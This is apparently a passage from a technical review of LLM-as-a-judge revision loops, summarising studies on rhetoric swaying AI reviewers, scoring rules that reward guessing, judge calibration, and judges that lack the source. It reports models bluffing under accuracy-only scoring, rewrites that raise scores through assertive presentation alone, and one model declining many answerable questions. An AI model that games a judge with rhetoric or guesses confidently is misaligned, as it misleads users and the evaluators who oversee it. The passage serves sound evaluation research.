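The study used 120 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, 20 from each of six bands of human rating. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper 12 times, changing six aspects of its presentation one at a time, each in two opposite directions, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Five AI reviewers scored the originals and the rewrites under an ordinary prompt and a strict one. Testing opposite directions is a useful control because both versions would score higher if the reviewers liked any rewriting.

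These are the average changes in the overall score, in points.

| Aspect | One direction | Change | Opposite direction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of novelty | more assertive | +0.19 | more cautious | −0.35 |
| Evidence | comparisons emphasised | +0.29 | comparisons played down | −0.30 |
| Scope | broader | +0.14 | narrower | −0.29 |
| Contributions | signposted | +0.19 | woven into the text | +0.05 |
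| Technical language | more formal | +0.14 | plainer | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | more sophisticated | +0.02 | simpler | +0.01 |

In the row on novelty, which is the closest match to confident wording, cautious phrasing lowered scores almost twice as much as assertive phrasing raised them. This fits EMBER's finding that judges react most to doubt. Fancier vocabulary made no difference to scores.

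Switching from the ordinary prompt to the strict one lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, so the reviewer's instructions affected scores much more than any one of these changes. But the strict prompt didn't make reviewers consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. Small score changes also matter near a threshold, and changing how evidence was framed shifted the probability of a "weak accept" by 13 percentage points on average.

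The effects vary widely around these averages, depending on which models rewrite and review. Under the strict prompt, emphasising the evidence raised the scores GPT-5 mini gave by 0.39 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and by 0.78 when Opus did. The scores Qwen 3.5 Flash gave rose by 0.03 and 0.53, respectively. Under the ordinary prompt, Opus's broader claims raised Qwen's scores by 0.48 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.05. When the rewriter changed all six aspects at once, scores rose substantially for Opus's versions and hardly at all for GPT-5.5's. A developer who has measured the effect of rhetoric with one generator and one judge would need to measure it again after replacing either.

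Li, Wang and colleagues also gave some rewriters a reviewer's feedback before their last rewrite and compared them with a no-report control, an equally long run without feedback. The rewriters that received feedback did not consistently do better. So a loop's score may rise without any help from the judge's criticism, at least when the generator can change only the presentation.

Two features of the study make its numbers less reliable. Automatic checks protected citations, equations and figure files, but not the meaning of each sentence, so some rewrites may have changed a paper's claims. Low scores also tended to rise and high ones to fall, which may again be random variation. This second problem doesn't affect the comparison between versions rewritten in opposite directions, because both started from the same original.

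### A scoring rule that pays for guesses

Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the generator has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p,$$

and its expected score for saying "I don't know" is 0. Guessing wins whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the guess has one chance in a hundred. This would be true with a perfect judge that paid no attention to wording.

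*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), argues that most benchmarks use this rule and that it helps keep models bluffing. They compare a model that admits when it is unsure with an otherwise similar model that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on such a benchmark, so developers who train and choose models by that score will end up with models that guess.

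The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a wrong answer cost $c$ points while "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. To make answering worthwhile above a chosen probability $t$, set $c/(1+c) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. If a generator is 90% sure, its expected score from answering is $0.9 - 3(0.1) = 0.6$, so it should answer. At 75% the expected score is 0, and at 60% it is $0.6 - 3(0.4) = -0.6$, so the generator should respond "I don't know".

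Over a whole test, the two rules can rank guessing and admitting ignorance in opposite orders. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 10 of those 40 right and 30 wrong. Under the first rule, it scores about 70 by guessing and 60 by admitting ignorance. With the penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it scores about $70 - 3(30) = -20$ by guessing and still scores 60 by admitting ignorance.

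All this assumes that the grader recognises every wrong answer, which a model judge doesn't. Suppose the judge accepts all right answers but also a share $m$ of wrong ones. The expected score for answering is then $p + (1-p)\,[m - c(1-m)]$, and with $c = t/(1-t)$ the point at which answering becomes worthwhile drops from $t$ to

$$\frac{t-m}{1-m}.$$

With $t = 0.75$, a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers lowers the confidence needed to justify a guess to about 0.69, and one that accepts half of them lowers it to 0.5. If the judge accepts three quarters, the threshold falls to zero, and any guess with some chance of being right again improves the expected score. An invented citation therefore weakens the penalty if it leads the judge to accept more wrong answers. Withholding the source also weakens it, because the judge can't detect some errors without the source.

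Kalai and colleagues discuss scores that shape how developers train and select models, but the generator in an ordinary evaluator-optimizer loop doesn't learn from its score. The scoring rule affects it through the stopping condition. If "I don't know" earns 0 and the loop stops at 8 out of 10, the loop will keep sending back an honest "I don't know" until the generator gives a definite answer or the revision budget runs out. Penalizing errors doesn't change that. The developer has to let the loop end on a justified "I don't know", perhaps by passing the question to a person.

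### Telling the generator the rule

Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold in the prompt to tell the model when to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow such an instruction. The scoring rule comes from the later version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which gives $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rule leads to the same decisions as the penalty because answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns $t$.

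Moon used 12 checkpoints, three stages of training from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. They also barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that a given answer was right and asked only whether to give it, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

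Larger models do somewhat better. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than if they had never answered. They can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions, although it was instructed to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

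A program can apply the threshold instead. It prompts the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the corrected figure is below $t$. Raising the threshold can therefore never produce more answers. In Moon's test, this method beat the "I abstain" line at $t = 0.5$ when the correction came from the same questions, but did worse than the line at $t = 0.75$ when it came from a different set. The method therefore needs known answers from the task at hand. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow stated targets, after an earlier training method had failed to make them vary their behavior with the target.

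### The judge's confidence in its own verdict

A developer could avoid some of these errors by having the judge output a confidence level with each verdict. The loop would accept high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a person. This works only if the confidence levels match the judge's accuracy, so that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study first released in August 2025, checked this for 14 judges. They used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. Each judge picked an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then grouped the verdicts into bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

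$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_i - \text{conf}_i\bigr|,$$

where band $i$ holds $n_i$ of the $N$ verdicts, $\text{acc}_i$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_i$ is their average confidence. A judge that claims 90% for all its verdicts and gets 70% right has an error of 20 points.

Most of the judges were overconfident. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, with a calibration error of 39 points. High confidence was sometimes justified, as GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time in the most extreme band (above 90 or below 10). But Llama-3.3-70B put 43% of its verdicts in that band and was right on only 54% of them, so a loop that relied on its confident verdicts would be using judgments close to chance.

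Some of the lowest scores are puzzling. For example, Mistral-Nemo was right on 20.3% of pairs, although choosing at random between two answers should get 50%. The verdicts counted as errors may include some that weren't simply wrong, such as those that changed when the answers swapped places. If so, the weakest judges' calibration errors partly measure inconsistency.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't reliably correct overconfidence, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Tian and colleagues also ran each judge ten times per pair and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. This lowered DeepSeek-R1's error from 12 points to 7 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 18 to 35.

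The proposed correction is a "fuser", a model that reads the verdicts, confidence figures and explanations of several judges and then gives its own verdict. The table compares models working alone and as fusers.

| Model | Right alone (%) | ECE alone | Right as fuser (%) | ECE as fuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 86.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 81.7 | 9.1 |
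| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 80.0 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 68.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 44.1 |

The fair baseline is a simple majority vote of the judges, which was right on 80.0% of pairs with an error of 10.8. Against that baseline, Claude Sonnet 4's large improvement shrinks to less than two points, and GPT-4.1 doesn't improve accuracy at all. Qwen3 does help, since it was right in 34 of the 46 cases where it overruled the majority. GPT-4o was right in 6 of 118. DeepSeek-R1 was among the best judges on its own but a poor fuser, so a developer can't choose a fuser by its accuracy as a judge.

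Voting has limits because judges tend to fail on the same questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models this by letting the chance of a correct verdict vary from question to question, with a correlation $\rho$ between the judges' results. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the same formula gives 71.4%, so the two extra judges add 1.4 percentage points.

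## What the judge is shown: revision with and without the source

The assistant in the earlier example told a user that its three retrieved passages did not settle the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Kumar and colleagues gave this reply to a judge three times without the passages, and each time the judge found nothing wrong with it. The reply is fluent and careful, and an assistant should decline to guess when information is missing. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them puts the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

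Kumar and colleagues compared the same judge without the source ("blind") and with it ("informed") on seven public datasets, both at finding errors and in revision loops. All three authors work at a company, Hosho. They recorded 83 testable predictions in advance, but in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet check the dates. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 came out in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

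### Why a better judge can't make up for a missing source

Imagine the house-extension reply in two situations. In one, the passages don't mention cost and the reply is right. In the other, they give a price range and the reply is wrong. A blind judge reads exactly the same text in both, so it must flag the reply with the same probability $q$ in both. It is right with probability $q$ when the reply is wrong and $1-q$ when the reply is right, and the average is

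$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

No value of $q$ improves on a coin toss, and neither does a more capable model.

Most wrong answers do contain some clues. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a blind judge's prompt that lists them: suspiciously specific details, contradictions of well-known facts, false confidence, inconsistency within the answer, and plausible invention. The house-extension reply has none of these. A judge's general knowledge also sometimes covers the point at issue. A blind judge can therefore do better than chance, but how much better has to be measured.

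Kumar and colleagues measured this on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, where people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but scored only about 0.01 higher without the document.

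The document helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Gemini flagged 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Its balanced accuracies imply that the document also helped it catch more of the unsupported claims, about 74% instead of 58%.

Making the blind judge check the answer for contradictions didn't help either. On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the statements that conflict with the retrieved passages, this check cut the share of errors found from 65% to 30%. An answer can be consistent with itself and still contradict its source. A system built around a small model that only tests whether one text follows from another found about as many errors on RAGTruth as Gemini did when shown the source, with a quarter fewer false alarms. This system also had the source, but it couldn't write criticism. It failed on summaries, where it treated paraphrases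 as unsupported and flagged 92% of correct summaries.

These results come from only three judges, so they don't set a limit on what a blind judge could achieve. The source also doesn't always help. It raised balanced accuracy by only 0.011 on summaries of long documents, and it lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points on two sets of translations out of English. On RAGTruth, the measured benefit depends on how one decides whether a complaint refers to a marked error. The source raised the share of errors found by 26 points when a small language model made that decision, but it made no clear difference under a stricter rule based on overlapping quotations. The LLM-AggreFact figures avoid this problem because the judge only has to say whether the document supports the claim.

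### One round of revision on IFEval

Kumar and colleagues measured how blind and informed reports affect revision using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 constraints in total. Before revision, they met about 84% of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, each generator revised its own once, and a program checked the revised responses.

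The source here is the instruction. The generator always had it, and so did the informed judge, but the blind judge saw only the response. In the no-report control, the generator was told to revise but received no criticism. In another condition, the generator received an exact list of failed constraints from the checking program, which shows what it could do with a perfect report. The table gives the number of constraints that each version fixed and broke. Some of the fixed counts are calculated from the broken counts and the net changes.

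| What the generator received | Fixed | Broken | Net change | Passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge's report | 90 | 331 | −241 | 70% |
| No report | 98 | 56 | +42 | 87% |
| Informed judge's report, naming constraint types only | 93 | 78 | +15 | 85% |
| Informed judge's report, in free text | 128 | 64 | +64 | 88% |
| Exact list from the program | about 111 | 13 | about +98 | 90% |

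For the blind judge and the control, the changes in the pass rate are

$$\frac{90-331}{1664} = -14.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{98-56}{1664} = +2.5\%.$$

The blind judge's reports left the responses 17 points worse than no reports. They led to about as many fixes as the control but nearly six times as many breaks. Only about 266 constraints were failing at the start, so breaking 331 would have been a net loss even if the generator had fixed all of them.

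The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the generator broke while editing for other reasons. A false alarm can therefore damage parts of an answer that the judge never criticised.

The informed judge looks less useful when compared with the control. Its free-text reports raised the pass rate by 3.8 points over the original drafts. But the control gained 2.5 points just from having the generator reread the instruction and revise, so the reports can account for only about 1.3 points, or 22 constraints. On a subset of 300 responses, the control gained more in the first round than the informed judge did, 5.9 points against 4.8. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't claim that the informed judge beats the control on IFEval.

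### Hidden constraints and repeated rounds

One objection to this experiment is that few developers would ask a judge to criticise a response without telling it the task. More commonly, the judge sees the user's request but not the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the generator. Suppose the online shop's system prompt limits replies to 60 words. A judge that hasn't been shown the limit may suggest adding more detail about store credit, and the generator will break the limit by doing so.

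Kumar and colleagues tested this case on the 300-response subset. A language model rewrote each user's request to remove every requirement about format, length, case, keywords and structure, and the judge saw the rewritten request with the response. Acting on the judge's reports fixed 28 constraints and broke 66. The pass rate fell by 8.0 points (interval 4.1 to 11.9) and ended 13.9 points below the control. Two repeats gave falls of 8.0 and 8.4 points. When the judge saw only the response, the pass rate fell by 12.0 points, so knowing the topic of the request helped only a little. The researchers ran this test on one dataset, after committing to their predictions, but it is closer than the main experiment to how people use judges.

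The original blind loop also ran for three rounds on this subset, with new reports each time, and the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. Most of the drop came in the first round. With the informed judge, the pass rate rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points, to about 92.6%, while the control ended at 89.9%. That lead may be fragile, since the judge normally combined three samples of its own output, and with only one sample the pass rate ended at 87.4%, below the control.

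Showing the judge only some of the constraints was enough to avoid the harm. When it saw a random 63% of them, one round of revision raised the pass rate by 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 when it saw them all. Acting on fewer of the blind judge's complaints reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In a separate run, acting on all of them lowered the pass rate by 10.1 points, and acting only on the most serious one lowered it by 3.8. If a developer can't give the judge the source, ignoring its complaints is safer than acting on even the most serious one.

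### Factual questions and arithmetic

The IFEval result doesn't fully carry over to other tasks. Kumar and colleagues ran the same one-round loop on 300 questions from HaluEval QA, which supplies a background passage with each question, and on 300 maths problems from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B wrote and revised all the answers. The blind judge saw the question and answer but not the background passage on HaluEval, and the worked solution but not the problem on GSM8K. These are the changes in the percentage of correct answers.

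| What the generator received | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Blind Gemini's report | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Blind Haiku's report | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| No report | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Informed Gemini's report | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Informed Haiku's report | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Notice that the answer was wrong, from the answer key | +4.7 | +3.0 |

On HaluEval, blind Gemini and the control differ by only two answers out of 300. The blind loop ended below its starting point, but the experiment can't show that the reports caused the drop, because asking for a revision without a report led to about the same drop.

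On GSM8K, the control did worst of all, turning 69 of the 265 correct solutions (26%) into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a generator can check a constraint by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult when it checks a finished calculation. Another experiment produced a similar pattern. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seems to have treated the message as an order to change the answer.

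The control also puts more answers at risk than the judges do, because it revises every answer, while an answer is left alone if a judge reports no defect in it. A blind judge can therefore beat the control on GSM8K without giving any useful advice, just by reporting no defect in some of the right answers. A developer should compare a loop with the unrevised drafts as well as with a no-report control, because the unrevised drafts are the harder baseline to beat on a task like this one.

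The informed judges' results on GSM8K show that a few false alarms can outweigh a judge's useful criticism. Gemini's reports led the generator to fix 23 of the 35 wrong solutions, while the bare notice from the answer key led it to fix about 9. But Gemini's reports also led it to break 29 of the 265 right solutions, and it broke none with the answer key. Because far more solutions were right than wrong to begin with, the broken solutions outnumbered the extra repairs.

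Haiku was better at this, and its informed reports improved results on all three datasets. The test with Haiku was exploratory, but every change kept its sign in two repeats. On IFEval, revision with Haiku's informed reports gained 7.1, 6.5 and 5.0 points in the three runs, against 5.9 for the control on the same responses, so it has no clear advantage there either. Blind reports did harm with both judges, although the harm was sometimes small, while the benefit of showing a judge the source depended heavily on the judge.

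A no-report control is also useful in open-ended writing, where no program can check the result. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. A model evaluator scored the revisions on WritingBench, where the original drafts had scored 72.33 points.

| Feedback | Gain in points |
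|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice, the same for every draft | +1.01 |
| Criticism written for a different draft | +0.55 |
| Criticism from an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | +1.49 |
| Criticism from a smaller critic trained for this generator | +2.78 |

Revising without feedback would have produced two thirds of the gain seen with the untrained critic. The trained critic did much better, and the benefit vanished when its criticisms were shuffled among the drafts, so their content must have mattered. These gains are less certain than the IFEval results, because the evaluator is a language model and could reward the same superficial changes that critics ask for.

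### Precision and its limits

Kumar and colleagues explain how well their loops perform by the precision of the judge's reports, the share of its complaints that point to real defects. The reports seem to differ more in how much they damage than in how much they repair. On IFEval, fixes varied only from 90 to 128, while breaks ranged from 13 to 331.

A rough calculation shows how much precision a loop needs. Suppose a share $p$ of the judge's complaints is correct, the generator repairs a real defect with probability $r$, and it spoils something with probability $s$ when it acts on a false alarm. The expected gain from each complaint is

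$$pr - (1-p)s,$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{s}{r+s}.$$

If $r = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$, the loop improves the output when more than a quarter of the judge's complaints are correct. If $s$ is also 0.6, more than half must be correct. The precision needed therefore depends on the generator. The real requirement is higher than these figures because they leave out damage to parts that the judge never mentioned.

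To test the idea, the researchers changed the form of the informed judge's report on the 300-response subset while keeping the judge the same. The pass rate rose by 7.4 points with the exact list from the program, 5.9 with free text, 3.6 with a bare score from 1 to 5, and 1.3 with a list of constraint types. The exact list named only constraints that had failed, whereas free text wrongly flagged 51.9% of the satisfied constraints and the list of types wrongly flagged 60.5%. The pass rate therefore rose most with the most precise report and least with the least precise. The bare score, which names no defect, did worse than no report, which raised the pass rate by 5.9 points.

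Kumar and colleagues rightly call this account a description, not a confirmed prediction. They had predicted a different order for the IFEval results and noticed the pattern in precision only after that prediction failed. They then predicted the same pattern for HaluEval and GSM8K, and it appeared in both. But each of those tests ranked only three kinds of report, so the predicted order had a one in six chance of appearing by luck. One of the three was the answer key, which contains no false complaints and led to no right answers being made wrong, so part of the order was nearly settled in advance.

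Some other results fit the account less well. Asking the judge whether a response met every constraint, instead of whether it was good, cut false alarms on satisfied constraints from 55% to 41%. Yet the pass rate rose by 5.5 points with the more specific question and 6.5 with the vaguer one, a difference within noise. Informed Haiku also beat the answer key on HaluEval and GSM8K, although no judge can be more precise than a correct answer key. The key showed only that an answer was wrong, while Haiku could explain why, so a report has to be specific as well as correct.

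In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged expert criticisms of video captions in controlled ways and trained models on the results. With intact criticisms, the trained model picked the better of two captions 89.8% of the time. This fell to 56.6% when the criticisms left out a needed correction, and to 47.1%, slightly below chance, when they contained an incorrect one. Criticisms from a Gemini model gave 62.0% when Gemini had seen the video and 44.5% when it hadn't. False criticism did more harm than missing criticism here too, although the models learned from it in training and didn't use it to revise a draft.

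Agents also have to act on correct criticism when they revise. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares ways of organising groups of agents that solve maths problems. In a test with Gemma 3 27B, the reviewer in one group had a precision of 0.88, but the agents acted on only 9% of its useful criticisms. Another group repaired more answers with a reviewer whose precision was 0.72, and its agents acted on 74% of the useful criticisms. Raising the reviewer's precision would have done little for the first group until its agents acted on more of the criticism.

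The generator's ability matters for the same reason. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a program reported every remaining violation of rules about length, wording and structure, and models had up to eight attempts to correct them. Average success across 19 models ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the generators in the IFEval loop, reached 75.8%, and Qwen3 14B reached 43.2%. A stronger generator would probably make better use of correct reports, but it might also follow wrong ones more closely, since Kim and colleagues found that larger models implemented the same criticism more fully than smaller ones. Nobody has repeated the IFEval loop with a current frontier model as the generator, so whether blind reports would do it more or less harm is unknown.

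### A reference answer is not the source

Many developers already have a correct answer to each test question and may want to give the judge that answer instead of a long source document. Kumar and colleagues tried this on FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. Each article also has a reference summary written by a person.

| What the judge saw beside the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
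|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference was no better than giving it neither text, and giving it the reference along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. If an article gives the cause of a fire and the number of people injured, but the reference gives only the number injured, a judge that relies on the reference will flag a true sentence about the cause. Comparing two short summaries is also easier than searching an article, which may be why the judge relied on the reference even when it also had the article, though the experiment didn't test this.

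*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a similar problem with judges given a short record alongside the full texts. They relied on the record and missed errors they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these errors again, but their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. The warning seems to have made them switch from the record to the texts rather than weigh the two.

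References do help when a question has only one right answer. On HaluEval QA, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the background passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of that last score comes from right answers being easy to recognize, since they repeat the reference. But the judge also caught 88% of wrong answers with the reference, compared with 85% with the passage. A reference suits a question about a date or a name, but the judge needs the source to assess a summary or a letter.

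Giving the judge passages from the wrong document is worse than giving it no source. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge another question's passages on RAGTruth, false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 with no source to 20.9. The right passages reduced them to 7.5. Mixing the right passages with up to ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Retrieving the right document therefore matters more to a developer than removing every irrelevant one.

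### How much source, and in what form

A judge may not need the whole source to find errors. On 166 RAGTruth answers, researchers gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. However, false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test did not meet the standard the researchers had set.

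The recall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the judge still found 87.0% of the errors when it had everything except those nearest sentences. A judge that can't find support for a claim tends to flag it, so it caught most errors, but its false alarms nearly tripled. The nearest sentences help mainly by keeping the judge from flagging correct claims, so a developer who shortens a source should track false alarms as well as missed errors.

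When the researchers numbered the source sentences and told the judge to cite one for every defect, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell by only half a point. In the refund example, a judge that had to cite the policy would find no rule to support its complaint about a missing return address. The improvement was smaller than the researchers had predicted, and because the sample contained only 33 error-free answers, it amounts to about 16 fewer false complaints.

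Telling the judge what the answer was required to do had a larger effect on false alarms. Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of showing or withholding the question, the source and a set of stated requirements, then averaged each item's effect over every order in which the three could be added. The source added 32 percentage points to recall. The requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, the most of the three, and showing the question improved neither measure. The judge in the citation test already had the requirements, so the two reductions in false alarms can't simply be added.

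More detailed instructions aren't always better. On IFEval, a list of 25 types of constraint increased the share of violations the judge found by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points. Having the judge restate a long source before judging lowered its accuracy on summaries from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

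## Table recognition: choosing the best draft by judge score

A judge with access to the source may still fail to identify the best of several similar drafts. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested this on a task in which a model converts a picture of a table into HTML. The judge was given the picture, so it could check every cell. On one of two datasets, the drafts it scored highest were worse on average than the first drafts. On the other, they were better, but achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

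### Eight drafts of each table

Kim used 476 tables from FinTabNet, a collection from company annual reports, and 272 from OmniDocBench, which covers academic papers, textbooks, newspapers and handwritten notes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was both generator and judge. The generator wrote the first draft from only a picture of the table. The judge then compared the draft with the picture, scored it from 0 to 100 and listed up to five errors. The generator used the picture, its previous draft and the error list to write a new draft. If the judge listed no errors, the generator got a general instruction to improve the table. The loop always ran for seven revisions, producing eight drafts per table.

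Both datasets include the correct HTML for every table. The program hid this HTML from the generator and the judge during the loop and used it afterwards to calculate each draft's TEDS, a similarity score from 0 to 1.

Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced TEDS, which treats HTML as a tree. The table branches into a header and a body, these branch into rows, and the rows branch into cells. The edit distance between two tables is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into the other. Adding or deleting a node costs 1, and so does changing how many rows or columns a cell spans. Changing a cell's text costs between 0 and 1, depending on how much of it differs. Then

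$$\text{TEDS} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{number of nodes in the larger tree}}.$$

Suppose this is the correct table:

| Item | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Assets | |
| Cash | 40 |

The table's tree has 12 nodes: the table, the header, the body, three rows and six cells. One draft misreads 40 as 46. Half of that cell's characters are wrong, so the edit distance is 0.5 and TEDS is $1 - 0.5/12 = 0.96$. Another draft has every figure right but stretches "Assets" across both columns as a heading. Matching the dataset's markup would require changing one cell's span and restoring the empty cell, so the distance is 2 and TEDS is $1 - 2/12 = 0.83$. Most readers would prefer the second draft. TEDS is deterministic, but it measures closeness to the dataset's markup, which isn't quite the same as getting the table right.

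### The oracle and recovery

Best-of-n selection means generating several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. The most it could achieve is the result of an oracle, which always picks the best draft by ground truth. If $F$, $J$ and $O$ are the average TEDS of the first drafts, the judge's choices and the oracle's choices, then recovery is the share of the oracle's gain that the judge obtains:

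$$\text{recovery} = \frac{J - F}{O - F}.$$

The table gives the average change in TEDS from the first draft. Kim tried three rules for choosing among drafts that tied for the top judge score.

| Draft kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's top score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Judge's top score, random if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Judge's top score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
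| Any draft at random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Last draft | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Oracle's choice | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better drafts did exist on both datasets. With the earliest-draft rule, the judge's recovery was −33% on FinTabNet and 28% on OmniDocBench.

Recovery depends heavily on the baseline. If random choice replaces the first draft in the formula, the same selections recover 24.5% on FinTabNet and 19.4% on OmniDocBench. The FinTabNet judge therefore did better than choosing at random among the eight drafts but worse than keeping the first one. Random choice is a sensible baseline when all the drafts come from the same prompt, since none of them is special. In a revision loop, the developer can keep the first draft, so the judge's selections should be compared with that draft.

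### Ties and unstable rankings

The judge used only 12 different values for its 3,806 scores on FinTabNet, and about 80% of the scores were 95 or higher. When two drafts of the same table differed, it gave them equal scores 49.1% of the time on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even when the drafts' TEDS scores were at least 0.05 apart, it tied them 42.2% of the time on FinTabNet and 23.6% on OmniDocBench.

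On average, more than five of the eight drafts of a FinTabNet table shared the top score, so the tie rule often determined which draft was chosen. These drafts tended to get worse from round to round, so a rule favouring early drafts would do well even if the scores were meaningless. Kim compared the result with a simulation that kept the pattern of ties but made the scores uninformative, and couldn't distinguish the two.

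Judges that gave tied scores less often didn't choose better drafts. Kim had three other models rescore some of the FinTabNet drafts, and also tried a stricter prompt that made Gemini estimate the percentage of correct cells and structural elements. The third column counts only pairs of drafts that the judge scored differently.

| Judge | Differing drafts tied (%) | Better draft scored higher (%) | Change from first draft | Tables |
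|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 49.1 | 61.5 | −0.006 | 476 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 50.4 | 65.1 | −0.003 | 476 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 54.8 | −0.006 | 143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 45.9 | −0.010 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.9 | 57.9 | −0.005 | 75 |

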